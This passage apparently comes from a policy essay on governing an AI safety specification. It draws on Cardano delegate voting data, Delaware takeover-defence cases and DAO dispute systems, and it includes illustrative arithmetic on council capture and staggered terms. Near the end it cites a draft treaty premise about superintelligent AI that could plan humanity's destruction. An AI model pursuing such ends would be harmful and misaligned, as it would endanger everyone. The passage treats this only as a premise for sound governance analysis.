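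The protection is still weaker than it looks, because electing a new committee also takes 67 and 51 percent and doesn't require the old committee's consent. A coalition that can remove an obstructive committee can therefore install a friendly one and then change the constitution. The committee can delay a coalition of that size but can't permanently stop it.

Low participation makes such a coalition easier to assemble. By March 2026, ADA holders had assigned only about 15.7 percent of the currency to active delegates, so 67 percent of the active votes came to about 10.5 percent of the supply. The ten largest delegates controlled 48.7 percent of the active votes, enough to block any proposal that needs 67 percent. The 20 largest controlled 63.6 percent, just short of enough to pass one. An easy way to remove keepers is also of little use if hardly anyone uses it. ADA holders can switch delegates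 at any time for almost nothing, but 94 percent of those who delegated between September 2024 and August 2025 never did.

Cardano's code also enforces some limits before any vote. For example, it rejects any proposal that would take withdrawals from the common treasury above a cap, which was 350 million ADA for 2025. But delegates set that cap by a separate vote. A safety specification could contain similar automatic limits, and they would be only as secure as the procedure for changing the numbers in them.

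#### From votes to AI models

A vote on a blockchain can change a program on that blockchain but not an AI model in a company's data centre. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write that without a mature way to verify how a developer trained a model, "governance decisions lack teeth". They suggest that developers could put up a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove that they had followed the vote. Methods for producing such proofs are still far from usable on the most advanced models. Petrie and Aarne propose enforcement on the chip, which would help with rules that a chip can check, such as a limit on the computation used in a training run.

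Allen and colleagues also expect technical complexity to discourage non-experts from taking part, leaving a small group of specialists with most of the power. Developers have experimented with public input, but have little commercial reason to give up control. A council with real authority over a specification would probably need the backing of a law, a treaty or a powerful customer.

### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

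A specification has no share price by which outsiders could judge its keepers. A council could partly make up for this by testing each amendment on an archive of past requests and publishing every decision it would have changed. In the DNA example, people could then see which orders the new version would let through. But they would learn little from the archive about dangers that nobody had yet tried to create, and publishing some of its contents could be dangerous.

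Shareholders who dislike a new charter can sell, and DAO users can withdraw their money before a change takes effect. If an amendment loosens a rule about dangerous pathogens, the people who might be infected have no comparable way out. Copying the short delays used by DAOs would therefore achieve little unless somebody had the right to object during the delay and the power to stop the amendment. Because the people at risk can't put pressure on the rule's keepers by leaving, they also have a stronger claim to a vote or a representative than small shareholders do.

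Many of the corporate defenses worked fairly well because a specialist court could review how directors used them. Delaware judges struck down the Williams pill and AIM's bylaws after examining the directors' reasons. An AI council would have no such court unless its founders created one. Pahari and colleagues describe a private substitute that two DAOs have used to confirm vote results. Anyone can declare a result or dispute one by staking money, and token holders of a different organisation decide who is right. A panel of outside judges is a good idea, but checking a vote count is much easier than deciding whether an amendment was made in good faith. The panel would also need access to the council's records and a secure source of funds.

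The most serious difference is that some harms from AI may be irreversible. When a board wrongly rejects a bid, shareholders lose money, and those who own shares in many companies can offset the loss elsewhere. The draft treaty starts from the premise that creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

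That premise doesn't make every delay worthwhile, because an overlooked hazard can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that one successful capture in ten ends in catastrophe. With the earlier figures, the extra year from staggered terms lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2% × 30% × 10%, or 0.06 percentage points a year. If an uncorrected hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the same delay adds 10% × 1%, or 0.1 percentage points, so staggered terms alone would make catastrophe more likely.

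With the three-vote temporary restriction added, reformers could restrict the hazard after winning one renewal, as soon as they could if every council member came up for renewal each year. This removes the extra 0.1 percent, and a captor who wants to loosen the specification still has to win two renewals. Three captors could misuse the restriction, and some of that harm might also be irreversible, for instance if they stopped a system that patients depended on.
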